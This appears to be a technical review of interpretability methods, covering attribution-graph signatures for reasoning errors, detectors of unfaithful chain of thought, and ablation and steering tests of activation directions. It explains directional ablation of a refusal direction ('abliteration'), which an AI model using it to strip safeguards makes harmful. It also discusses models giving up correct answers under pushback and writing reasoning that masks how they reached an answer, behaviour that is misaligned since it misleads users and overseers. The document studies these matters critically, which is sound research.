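Researchers can also build a signature with the tools they use to find circuits. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* to detect mistakes in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), takes one written step, such as "14 + 7 = 21", builds a graph of the model's computation at that step, reduces the graph to a list of statistics, and uses these to predict whether the step is right.

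Despite its name, CRV produces a region in a space of graph statistics rather than a circuit account, although a circuit-finding tool produces every point in that space. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that the circuits a model uses for reasoning affect the shape of the graph, and that the shape differs when the reasoning fails. They state that their method "does not observe these circuits directly".

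### Building a graph for one step

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. The first step was to make its MLP layers easier to describe. For each one, Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder, a substitute that computes through a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it works as

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h)), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx W_{\text{out}} f$$

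where $h$ is the input to the MLP layer and $f$ is the list of feature activations. ReLU sets negative values to 0, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Each transcoder here had 131,072 features and kept 128 of them at each token. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what the layer does to its input. A transcoder can therefore take the layer's place in the computation.

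The second step was to build an attribution graph from these features. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the method holds the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed at their values on the given prompt, which makes the model linear around that input. The strength of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target. Suppose a feature for "multiply" receives a total input of 5, of which 4 comes from a feature with activation 2 and weight 2. If that earlier feature were silent and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 1.

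A transcoder never reproduces its layer's output perfectly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's as an extra node. These error nodes keep the output correct for the prompt being studied, but they can't be interpreted. Zhao and colleagues' statistics include how much influence comes from these nodes.

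An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns also leaves out how those patterns were computed, and shows only what the heads copied. In the indirect-object circuit, most of the heads matter because they change where the name movers attend, so the graph would miss that effect.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested how well such graphs recover a partly understood mechanism. It built a graph for GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", using transcoders that write to all later layers. Earlier work had found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones. The graph contained features that did this too, along with others that have no clear place in the task. One of these favoured even numbers after an odd year, and another, the 14th most influential of 137, favoured small numbers. Goodfire suggests that combining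 several prompts might remove some of the distracting features. A graph for one prompt therefore provides candidate features for a circuit, which researchers still have to group, name and test. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of the grouping and naming, which is otherwise slow manual work.

### From the graph to a prediction

CRV skips this interpretation. Zhao and colleagues computed each graph at the last token of a reasoning step and pruned it to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then calculated three families of statistics:

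| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global | number of active features, probability of the most likely next token, entropy of the next-token probabilities |
| Node | mean and maximum activation, mean influence, number of active features in each layer |
| Topological | density of connections, how central the most connected nodes are, length of the shortest path from input to output |

Density, for example, is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. A directed graph of 4 nodes can have 12 edges, so 3 edges give a density of 0.25, whatever the nodes represent.

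Finally, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on these statistics using gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

Training it required steps labelled correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues had Llama solve Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged every step. For the two artificial tasks, a program also checked whether the expression still had its original value after each step, and they kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed. The GSM8K labels came from the judge alone. On about 700 steps from the artificial tasks, people agreed with the judge 84.1% of the time and with one another 87.3% of the time.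 Most disagreements concerned steps after an earlier mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution.

### Accuracy and false alarms

CRV ranked wrong steps above right ones more reliably than any of the ten methods Zhao and colleagues compared it with. The ten methods included scores based on the output probabilities, measures of how activations change from layer to layer, and two probes. The table gives the AUROC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

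| Task | Steps that are wrong | CRV | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The best other method on each task used only the model's output scores. The probes did little better than chance, at 52.91 to 56.02. The choice of classifier doesn't explain the difference, because a logistic regression on the graph statistics scored 89.5 on arithmetic, while one on the activations scored 54.22. The Boolean result is the least certain of the three because its test set, a fifth of the 126,624 steps, contained only about 50 wrong steps.

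Even with an AUROC of 92, a detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when errors are rare. At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, Zhao and colleagues report false-positive rates of 79.17% for Boolean steps, 37.09% for arithmetic and 79.61% for GSM8K. About 200 of every 100,000 Boolean steps are wrong. The detector would flag 190 of them, along with about 79,000 of the 99,800 correct steps.

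| Per 100,000 steps | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Unflagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 190 | 79,012 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Arithmetic | 1,140 | 36,645 | 3.0% | 0.10% |
| GSM8K | 6,270 | 74,356 | 7.8% | 1.7% |

An alarm on a Boolean step is barely informative, since it raises the chance that the step is wrong only from 0.20% to 0.24%. The absence of an alarm is more informative on arithmetic, where it lowers the chance of an error from 1.2% to about 0.1% and applies to more than 60% of the steps.

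Someone willing to miss more errors could choose a stricter threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of alarms that were correct was 28.92% for arithmetic, compared with 5.59% for the best other method and about 1.2% for random guessing. For Boolean steps it was 0.97%, so no threshold is likely to make that detector useful. Building a graph for every step also takes orders of magnitude more computation than reading output scores or activations, which would rule out routine use anyway. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe CRV as a scientific instrument.

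### Where the wrong steps lie

Zhao and colleagues projected the statistics onto their first two principal components. Wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. Correct steps also filled an area where no wrong ones appeared, which the researchers call a "zone of computational integrity". They infer that the computation behind many wrong steps closely resembles that of a correct step, and that only correct reasoning can reach the zone.

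That arrangement would explain why the method is better at identifying correct steps than incorrect ones. A step inside the zone is probably right, but a step outside it could be right or wrong. The Assistant Axis had a similar asymmetry: positions near the assistant end were reliably harmless, while positions further away were hard to interpret.

However, the plot can't establish that wrong steps are excluded from the zone. GSM8K has about 8,160 right steps and 577 wrong ones. Even if both groups had the same distribution, the larger one would extend further at the edges. An outlying area that holds one step in a thousand would contain, on average, about 8 right steps and 0.6 wrong ones, and more often than not it would contain no wrong steps. The imbalance is greater in the artificial tasks, with about 80 right steps for each wrong one in arithmetic and 500 in the Boolean task. A fairer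 test would plot equal numbers of each, or count the wrong steps among new ones that fall in the zone. The classifier's scores show that the two groups differ, but saying that their average positions differ is a weaker claim than saying that errors never enter the zone.

### What the statistics may be measuring

Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic classifier without each family of statistics in turn. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 88.31 without the node statistics, to 89.62 without the global ones and to 90.89 without the topological ones. The topological statistics, which describe the shape of the graph, therefore contributed least, although the families overlap and one may make up for the loss of another. The global family also includes the probability and entropy of the next token, which can be calculated without a graph.

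Another global statistic, the total number of active features, is close to a measure of text length. Each transcoder keeps 128 features per token, so 32 layers give about 4,096 active features for every token so far. A step that ends at the 250th token has about a million of them, and one that ends at the 400th has about 1.6 million, whether or not the model has made a mistake. In a conference poster on the study, Zhao and colleagues give effect sizes for five statistics on GSM8K, and this total has the largest, with the averages for right and wrong steps 0.855 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 73, slightly above the full classifier's 70. The comparison is rough because the real distributions will not be exactly normal, but it suggests that length could account for much of the result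 on GSM8K.

Length and errors are likely to go together. Zhao and colleagues cut each solution off after its first mistake, so every wrong step comes after all the right steps in its solution. Longer problems are also harder. Llama gave the right final answer to 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operators and 52.8% of those with ten. But length can't fully explain CRV's lead over the other methods in arithmetic, because CRV kept that lead when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately. Expressions within each group have similar lengths, although the position of the step still varies.

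None of the ten methods in the comparison predicts errors from length or position alone. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found no single probe that located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) checked its probes against each step's relative position, its length, how many numbers it contains and whether it includes phrases such as "let me check". *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) added simpler attention statistics to each method to see whether they gave the same improvement as its signature, which is based on the geometry of attention graphs.

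Results from earlier graphs support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with graphs taken at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step they wanted to judge. The AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on the Boolean task, but on GSM8K it was 70.32, no lower than before. These graphs can't be traces of a mistake the model hasn't written yet, but they could reflect a faulty plan or a hard problem. The later graphs also record the mistake only indirectly, because a graph at the last token of a step shows how the model chooses what to write next.

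### Why the signature does not transfer

If the classifier had found a general sign of faulty reasoning, it should work on tasks it was not trained on. Mostly it didn't.

| Trained on | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best other method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

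The arithmetic classifier reached only 57.04 on GSM8K, although GSM8K also requires arithmetic, and did worse than a score that needs no training. In two of the combinations, the classifier scored below 50, meaning it ranked right steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Transfer succeeded only from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, where the classifier still beat the best other method.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different patterns of error in the computation. They may be right, but a classifier can also fail to transfer because the statistics have different ranges in different tasks. Suppose a tree trained on arithmetic separates steps with more than 600,000 active features from those with fewer. If nearly every GSM8K text is long enough to exceed that number, nearly all GSM8K steps fall on the same side of the split, even if errors arise in the same way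 in both tasks. Rescaling each statistic within each task would help tell these explanations apart. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but it could have learned to recognise the task and apply a separate rule to each.

### Two corrected mistakes

The results so far show only that graph statistics correlate with errors, but Zhao and colleagues write that the signatures are "not merely correlational". Their evidence is two arithmetic problems in which they changed one transcoder feature and the model got the answer right.

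The first was (7*((5+9)+7)). Llama correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 to it. CRV flagged the step, and the statistics that most influenced the classifier showed an unusually high activation. The researchers traced this to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they reran the model up to the mistake and held this feature at 0, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147.

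The second was (-(5+(4*9))). Llama reached 41 inside the brackets and then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. The classifier's most important statistics suggested that a signal for multiplication was missing. The researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature just before the wrong step, and Llama multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41.

These experiments show that the two features affect which operation the model writes next, at least on these prompts. They explain less about why the mistakes happened. The last layer's output goes almost directly into the token scores, so a multiplication feature there may do little more than raise the score of the word "Multiply". Removing it makes that word less likely, much as lowering its score directly would. To explain why the model favoured multiplication before it had finished the brackets, one would need to study the earlier layers, which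 these experiments did not alter.

The experiments also changed features, while the signature consists of graph statistics. Setting a feature to 0 may change the graph's density, number of nodes and maximum activation as well as the answer, but that doesn't show that any of these statistics contributed to the mistake. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the graph's statistics, or the classifier's score, moved towards those of a correct step. The two cases also needed opposite changes, because one had too much multiplication and the other too little. The maximum activation in the first problem is directly connected to the error, because the high value came from the feature that the researchers suppressed. Nothing comparable links density or the number of active features to either error.

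Two successes are also weak evidence of how often the method works. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many errors they tried to correct, whether the same change would spoil steps that were already right, or whether suppressing some other highly active feature would have helped as much. They present the study as exploratory and the result as a proof of concept. The result supports the modest claim that a flagged graph can lead a researcher to a feature worth testing. Two changes to individual features are not enough to support the broader claim that the error signatures have a causal role.

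*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built two attribution graphs for the same prompts, one traced back from the model's output and the other from a probe's score. For a probe meant to detect reasoning, ablating the nodes found only in the probe's graph changed none of the outputs, while ablating those found only in the output's graph changed 92%. This is not a clean comparison, because the second set of nodes was about four times as large and the probe detected reasoning only weakly on these prompts. Still, the result is a reason for caution, since it shows that a node can belong to an attribution graph and carry readable information without affecting the answer.

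### Graph signatures in other tasks

Several studies in 2026 applied the same idea to other kinds of failure. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied systems that give a model retrieved documents along with a question. They traced graphs for Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining several passages, using 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each set. Their graphs add up the influence of all features at a token, so each node represents a token at a particular layer.

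Guo and colleagues summarised each graph by six statistics, including the longest path, the density and how concentrated the influence is in one node. Graphs for right answers had longer paths, denser connections and more evenly spread influence. They interpret this as deeper integration of the evidence. But a longer path shows only that influence passed through more nodes, which a longer answer could also cause.

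A detector that used the whole graph as well as these statistics improved accuracy by an average of 11.53% over a baseline in which the model judged its own answers. This is a much easier comparison than CRV's, since it includes no probe and no score from the output probabilities of the answer itself. Neither comparison includes a measure of length. Half the answers in the test sets were right and half were wrong, which distorts the results less than it would for CRV because wrong answers are common in this setting. On a harder set with distracting passages, the model got 43.5% of the questions wrong.

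The study calls the answers it detects "unfaithful", but its labels record whether another language model judged the answer incorrect, so the detector finds errors, as CRV does. Under these labels, an answer that accurately repeats a mistaken document would count as unfaithful, and a correct answer from memory would count as faithful even if it ignored the documents.

On the harder set, Guo and colleagues found that wrong answers were associated with weaker connections among the question's tokens in the early layers. They then strengthened attention among those tokens, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 answers out of 667. This is broader evidence than two corrected sums, although the researchers tested the intervention on the same questions where they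 had found the pattern. The result supports a claim about attention between parts of the text. The intervention did not set the graph's depth or density, and the study doesn't report whether either changed.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared similar statistics, such as path depth and the number of layers a path spans, between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. The averages differed, but with so few answers this is only a starting point for a signature.

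A chain of thought can also be unfaithful in a stricter sense, when the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, the model may write a correct solution to justify an answer it had already settled on. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect this by comparing two descriptions of each solution, one from attribution graphs for its sentences and the other from the model's average activations on those sentences. They turned each description into a graph with one node per sentence and used the distance between the two graphs as the score.

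The distance sounds like a direct measure of the gap between what the model computed and what it wrote. But the networks that produce the two descriptions learn from labelled examples. For a solution with distance $s$ and label $y$, training minimises

$$(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\, m - s)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful solution and 0 for a faithful one, and $m$ is a fixed margin. Training thus pulls the two descriptions together when the label is "faithful" and pushes them apart when it is "unfaithful". A large distance on a new solution means that it resembles the examples labelled unfaithful. It isn't independent evidence of a mismatch.

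Shen and colleagues also tested CRV on the same task. On questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, their method was right 78.0% of the time and CRV 68.0%. Paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed, which requires no access to the model's internals, scored 67.8%. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets because the solutions were too long to trace in full. Their method traces only a few tokens per sentence, chosen because the model was uncertain about them and replacing them changed what followed.

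People assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. They had no access to the computation either, so agreement with their labels can't confirm that the detector has found solutions whose written steps differ from the internal ones. As with CRV, detectors transferred unevenly between datasets. A detector trained on TruthfulQA reached about 90% of the usual score, which combines precision and recall, on logic questions, but most transfers to or from a set of algebra problems reached less than half.

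## Testing whether a signature helps produce the behaviour

Researchers test whether a network uses the activity that a signature measures by changing that activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. This is easiest when the signature is a direction in activation space, because they can subtract the direction from an activation or add more of it, which they can't do with the density of a graph.

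Researchers usually check first that the direction predicts the behaviour. They then remove it, compare the effect with that of removing random directions, add it at several strengths and look for side effects. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applies most of these steps to one behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B. The model received 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. A panel of language models judged that Llama answered 58 of them and asked for clarification on the other 42.

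### Prediction beyond shuffled labels

Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe to predict whether it would answer or ask. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy on held-out prompts, averaged over the two groups, was 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Jalal-Kamali then repeated the whole procedure 200 times with the labels shuffled each time. At every layer from 16 onward, the real labels gave a higher accuracy than all 200 shuffles, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

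A direction may fail this test because it carries no information about the behaviour or because the sample is too small to reveal it. A direction that passes does carry information about the behaviour, but that information may have nothing to do with the model's decision. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the responses, reached 0.72 on the same labels. It could do so because some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and even a small model represents that. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.87 with 0.72 than with 0.5.

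### Removing the direction

To remove a direction, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h = (3, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h·v̂ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The component to subtract is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The new projection is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so any later component that projects this activation onto v̂ gets 0.

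Arditi, Obeso and colleagues call this directional ablation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They apply it at every layer and token position because otherwise later layers could write the component back.

Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means at layer 40 from half of the prompts, removed it while the model responded to the other half, then swapped the halves. Requests for clarification fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. If the effect is specific to this direction, the model's ordinary activity along it contributes to the behaviour. Something else also contributes, since 14 of the 44 requests remained.

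Removal can also do damage of its own. If ordinary activations have projections of around 2, a projection of 0 is itself unusual. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports a model that produced nonsense after directional ablation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) instead resets the projection to its average:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v$$

where μ is the mean activation. If the average projection is 2, the activation (3, 1) loses only 0.6 of its 2.6 and becomes (2.64, 0.52). This removes the differences between inputs but keeps the usual level, as mean ablation does for an attention head.

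### Random directions as a control

Almost any change to the activations might disturb a behaviour, so researchers repeat the removal with random directions. When Jalal-Kamali did this, requests for clarification went from 21 to 19 in one half and stayed at 23 in the other, although the wording of most responses changed. If removing random directions had reduced the requests about as much as removing the fitted direction did, the original result would not have been evidence about the fitted direction in particular.

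*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this control to study which grammatical information the language model BERT needs to predict words. A probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But removing that information from the final activations barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT did not use the information at that point, though it may have used it in earlier layers. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal.

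The control can also overturn a result. Elazar and colleagues removed information by repeatedly training a probe and deleting the directions it used. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with this method and with mean projection, which removes one direction per category. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.12% before any removal.

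| Information removed | Repeated probes | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

For two of the three properties, the older method did less damage than random removal, so its large effects are no evidence that BERT uses the information. For grammatical relations it needed 779 projections, more than the 768 numbers in BERT's activations, so it can have left little information of any kind. Mean projection needed 41 and passed the random-removal control every time. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model as extra input. This restored nearly all the accuracy after mean projection, which suggests the method had removed little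 else.

A random direction is a fair control only if removing it changes the activation by a similar amount. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/90 of the activation's length. The median length at layer 40 was 12.1, so removing a random direction there typically changes the activation by about 0.13. Removing the fitted direction probably changes it by much more, in which case Jalal-Kamali compared a larger change with a smaller one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) avoids this problem in a vision model by comparing each ablation with random changes of the same size. The equivalent here would be to subtract a random vector as long as the component that the ablation removes.

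One random direction is also too few for a comparison. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that adding back a particular direction after an ablation recovered 8.0 percentage points. Twenty-two random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. A single random direction could easily have recovered nothing, which would have made the chosen one look unusually effective.

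### Adding the direction at several strengths

In the opposite test, researchers add a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha\hat v$, and vary α. Jalal-Kamali did this at layer 40, and the share of requests for clarification rose steadily with α:

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Damage would more likely move the rate the same way whatever the sign of α, so it is hard to explain a steady change in both directions as damage. The results at ±3 are the most informative, because at ±12 the added vector is about as long as the activation itself. Jalal-Kamali removed random directions but didn't add them, so the study doesn't show how much adding one would have changed the rate.

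Removal and addition test different claims and need not agree. Assuming that random directions have no such effect:

| Removing it changes the behaviour | Adding it changes the behaviour | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction in ordinary runs, and more of it produces more of the behaviour |
| Yes | No | The model uses the direction, but the behaviour also needs something else or is already at its maximum |
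| No | Yes | The direction can influence the behaviour, but the model may not normally use it |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the model uses the direction |

### Side effects on other tasks

An intervention that changes the behaviour may also make the model worse at everything else, so researchers also test the altered model on unrelated tasks. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from six models changed their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 2.1 points, so general damage probably doesn't explain the paper's other results. But an exam can miss other side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that models without a refusal direction became more optimistic in unrelated decisions, and that a decline in following instructions did not explain the shift.

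Side effects also matter when comparing two directions, since one may have a stronger effect only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compared directions at the same level of disturbance. They tested this by steering three models towards saying that they don't know an answer. Of the questions that a model got wrong without settling on one particular answer, steering made it abstain on 18% to 44%, depending on the model. Random directions with the same side effect made it abstain on only 1% to 9%.

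Their main question was whether the direction that best predicts a property is also the best one for steering. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is the best linear probe, and as λ grows it turns towards the difference of means.

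For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes in all three models had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. When side effects were equal, the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. If a probe's direction fails to steer the model, the researcher may therefore simply have chosen the wrong direction for steering.

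In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering with a probe that had a perfect AUROC left a model using tools 1.24 times per problem on average, while steering with the difference of means cut this to 0.24. But in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which deals with conflicting instructions, the average of four probes scored 0.530 at steering and the difference of means only 0.156, even though the difference of means separated the cases best.

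### A readable variable that steering did not control

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect in language models. In behavioural economics, this is the tendency of people to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and fewer after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett asked whether models show the effect, whether a model represents the difference between open and settled outcomes, and whether that representation affects the risks it takes.

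They first gave 25 models short scenarios and asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The wording of the scenario affected the models' answers, but not in the way it affects people's. For example, larger settled losses led to higher wagers.

The internal tests used Gemma 3 4B. The difference between mean activations at layer 18 was computed from 756 pairs of prompts, with the outcome open in one prompt of each pair and settled in the other. A test on other pairs measured how often the settled prompt had the higher projection onto this difference.

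| Test prompts | Pairs | Settled version higher | Mean difference in projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 756 | 91.1% | 413 |
| Prompts that ask for a wager or risk choice | 324 | 80.6% | 137 |
| New prompts from another model | 28 | 92.9% | 444 |
| New prompts that ask for a wager or risk choice | 12 | 75.0% | 123 |

The variable is clearly readable, although the signal is only about a third as strong on prompts that ask for a decision. The variable did not predict the decisions. A projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs higher, but this difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero, once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject of the prompt, the size of the outcome and similar differences. Within pairs, the difference in projection correlated at 0.07 with the difference in wagers and at 0.00 with the difference in risk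 preference.

They then added the direction at the last token while the model answered 648 decision prompts. The table shows the average change compared with the model's answers to the same prompts without steering, excluding answers they could not read reliably.

| Strength | Prompts compared | Wager (francs) | Risk preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
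| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly whether the push was towards "settled" or "open", so the direction gave no control over them. Walsh and Barkett conclude that a model can represent a variable without relying on it for a decision. They think the direction most likely tracks whether the outcome is settled but is not connected to the process that chooses the numbers.

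That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast between readout and steering suggests. As a check on the method, they steered the model while it labelled each scenario as open or settled, a judgement the direction ought to affect. The share labelled "settled" rose only from 14.0% to 19.8% with a strong push one way and fell to 12.0% with a push the other way. If steering barely changes even this judgement, its failure to change wagers may reflect a weak intervention. (The check also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.)

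Walsh and Barkett reply that if the push were merely too weak, the opposite push should at least have produced an opposite change. But a push too weak to matter would produce only noise in either direction. It also isn't clear that Gemma's own wagers depend on whether an outcome is settled, because Walsh and Barkett report the behaviour of the 25 models together. If Gemma's wagers don't, there is no dependence for a direction to explain.

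The experiment had no removal test, no random directions and no confidence intervals. Steering also often disturbed the format of the answers. At a strength of −50, 222 of the 648 answers did not contain exactly two numbers. Walsh and Barkett limit their conclusion to this model, layer and token position.

### A direction for giving in to pushback

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) did use removal, and in three models instead of one. It studies what happens when a model answers a factual question correctly and the user then objects. A flip is a change from the correct answer to a wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families 568 trivia questions, with four kinds of objection and five wordings of each.

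For each model, they looked for questions on which it flipped after some objections and held firm after others. They used the same questions for both cases so that the direction would not just separate hard questions from easy ones. The direction is the average difference between the activations in the two cases. They projected activations onto it and used AUROC to score how well the projection told flips from holding firm. To calculate the score, they left out each question in turn and refitted the direction without it.

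Before collecting data, the researchers decided that a usable direction must score at least 0.70 and beat a threshold computed from shuffled labels. The shuffled-label test alone would have been a poor guide. A score of 0.569 passed it in Llama 1B, which had 84 suitable questions, while a score of 0.678 failed in the smallest Qwen model, which had only 17. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters met both conditions. The researchers removed the direction at every layer in two of those three and, for comparison, in one model that had failed.

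| Model | Score | Questions used to fit the direction | Questions in the removal test | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 61 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 84 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 75 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no detectable effect, but removing the one that scored 0.778 cut flips by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a direction's score predicts whether removing it will matter, and that scoring better than shuffled labels is not enough to predict an effect. They would not generalise a specific number from three models. Qwen2.5 14B, which scored 0.720, would have been a fourth case, but they postponed that test because of its cost.

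Their caution is justified, because the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap heavily and the 2.7-point difference between them is only about one standard error. The contrast with Llama is clearer, but Llama also differs from Qwen in its training. Braun (2025) offers broader support in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. In tests of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour, steering was more reliable where the difference of means separated the two groups better. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because Braun compared different behaviours while they compared different directions for the same property.

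Aamir and Bin Adil did not remove random directions. They treat the failed direction in Qwen 1.5B as a control, but that doesn't show what removing an arbitrary direction would do to the 7B model. They also never added the direction to see whether flips increased. The results support their modest conclusion that the direction has some causal role in Qwen 7B. About three quarters of the flips remained after they removed it.

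They also describe five measurement problems that could affect similar studies. Lower numerical precision changed the verdict on about one exchange in ten, so they ran everything at full precision. Counting withdrawn answers as flips reversed the result of one comparison between kinds of objection in Qwen 1.5B. Some wordings prompted replies to the objection itself, such as a statement that the model has no friends when the user had said its friends disagreed. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

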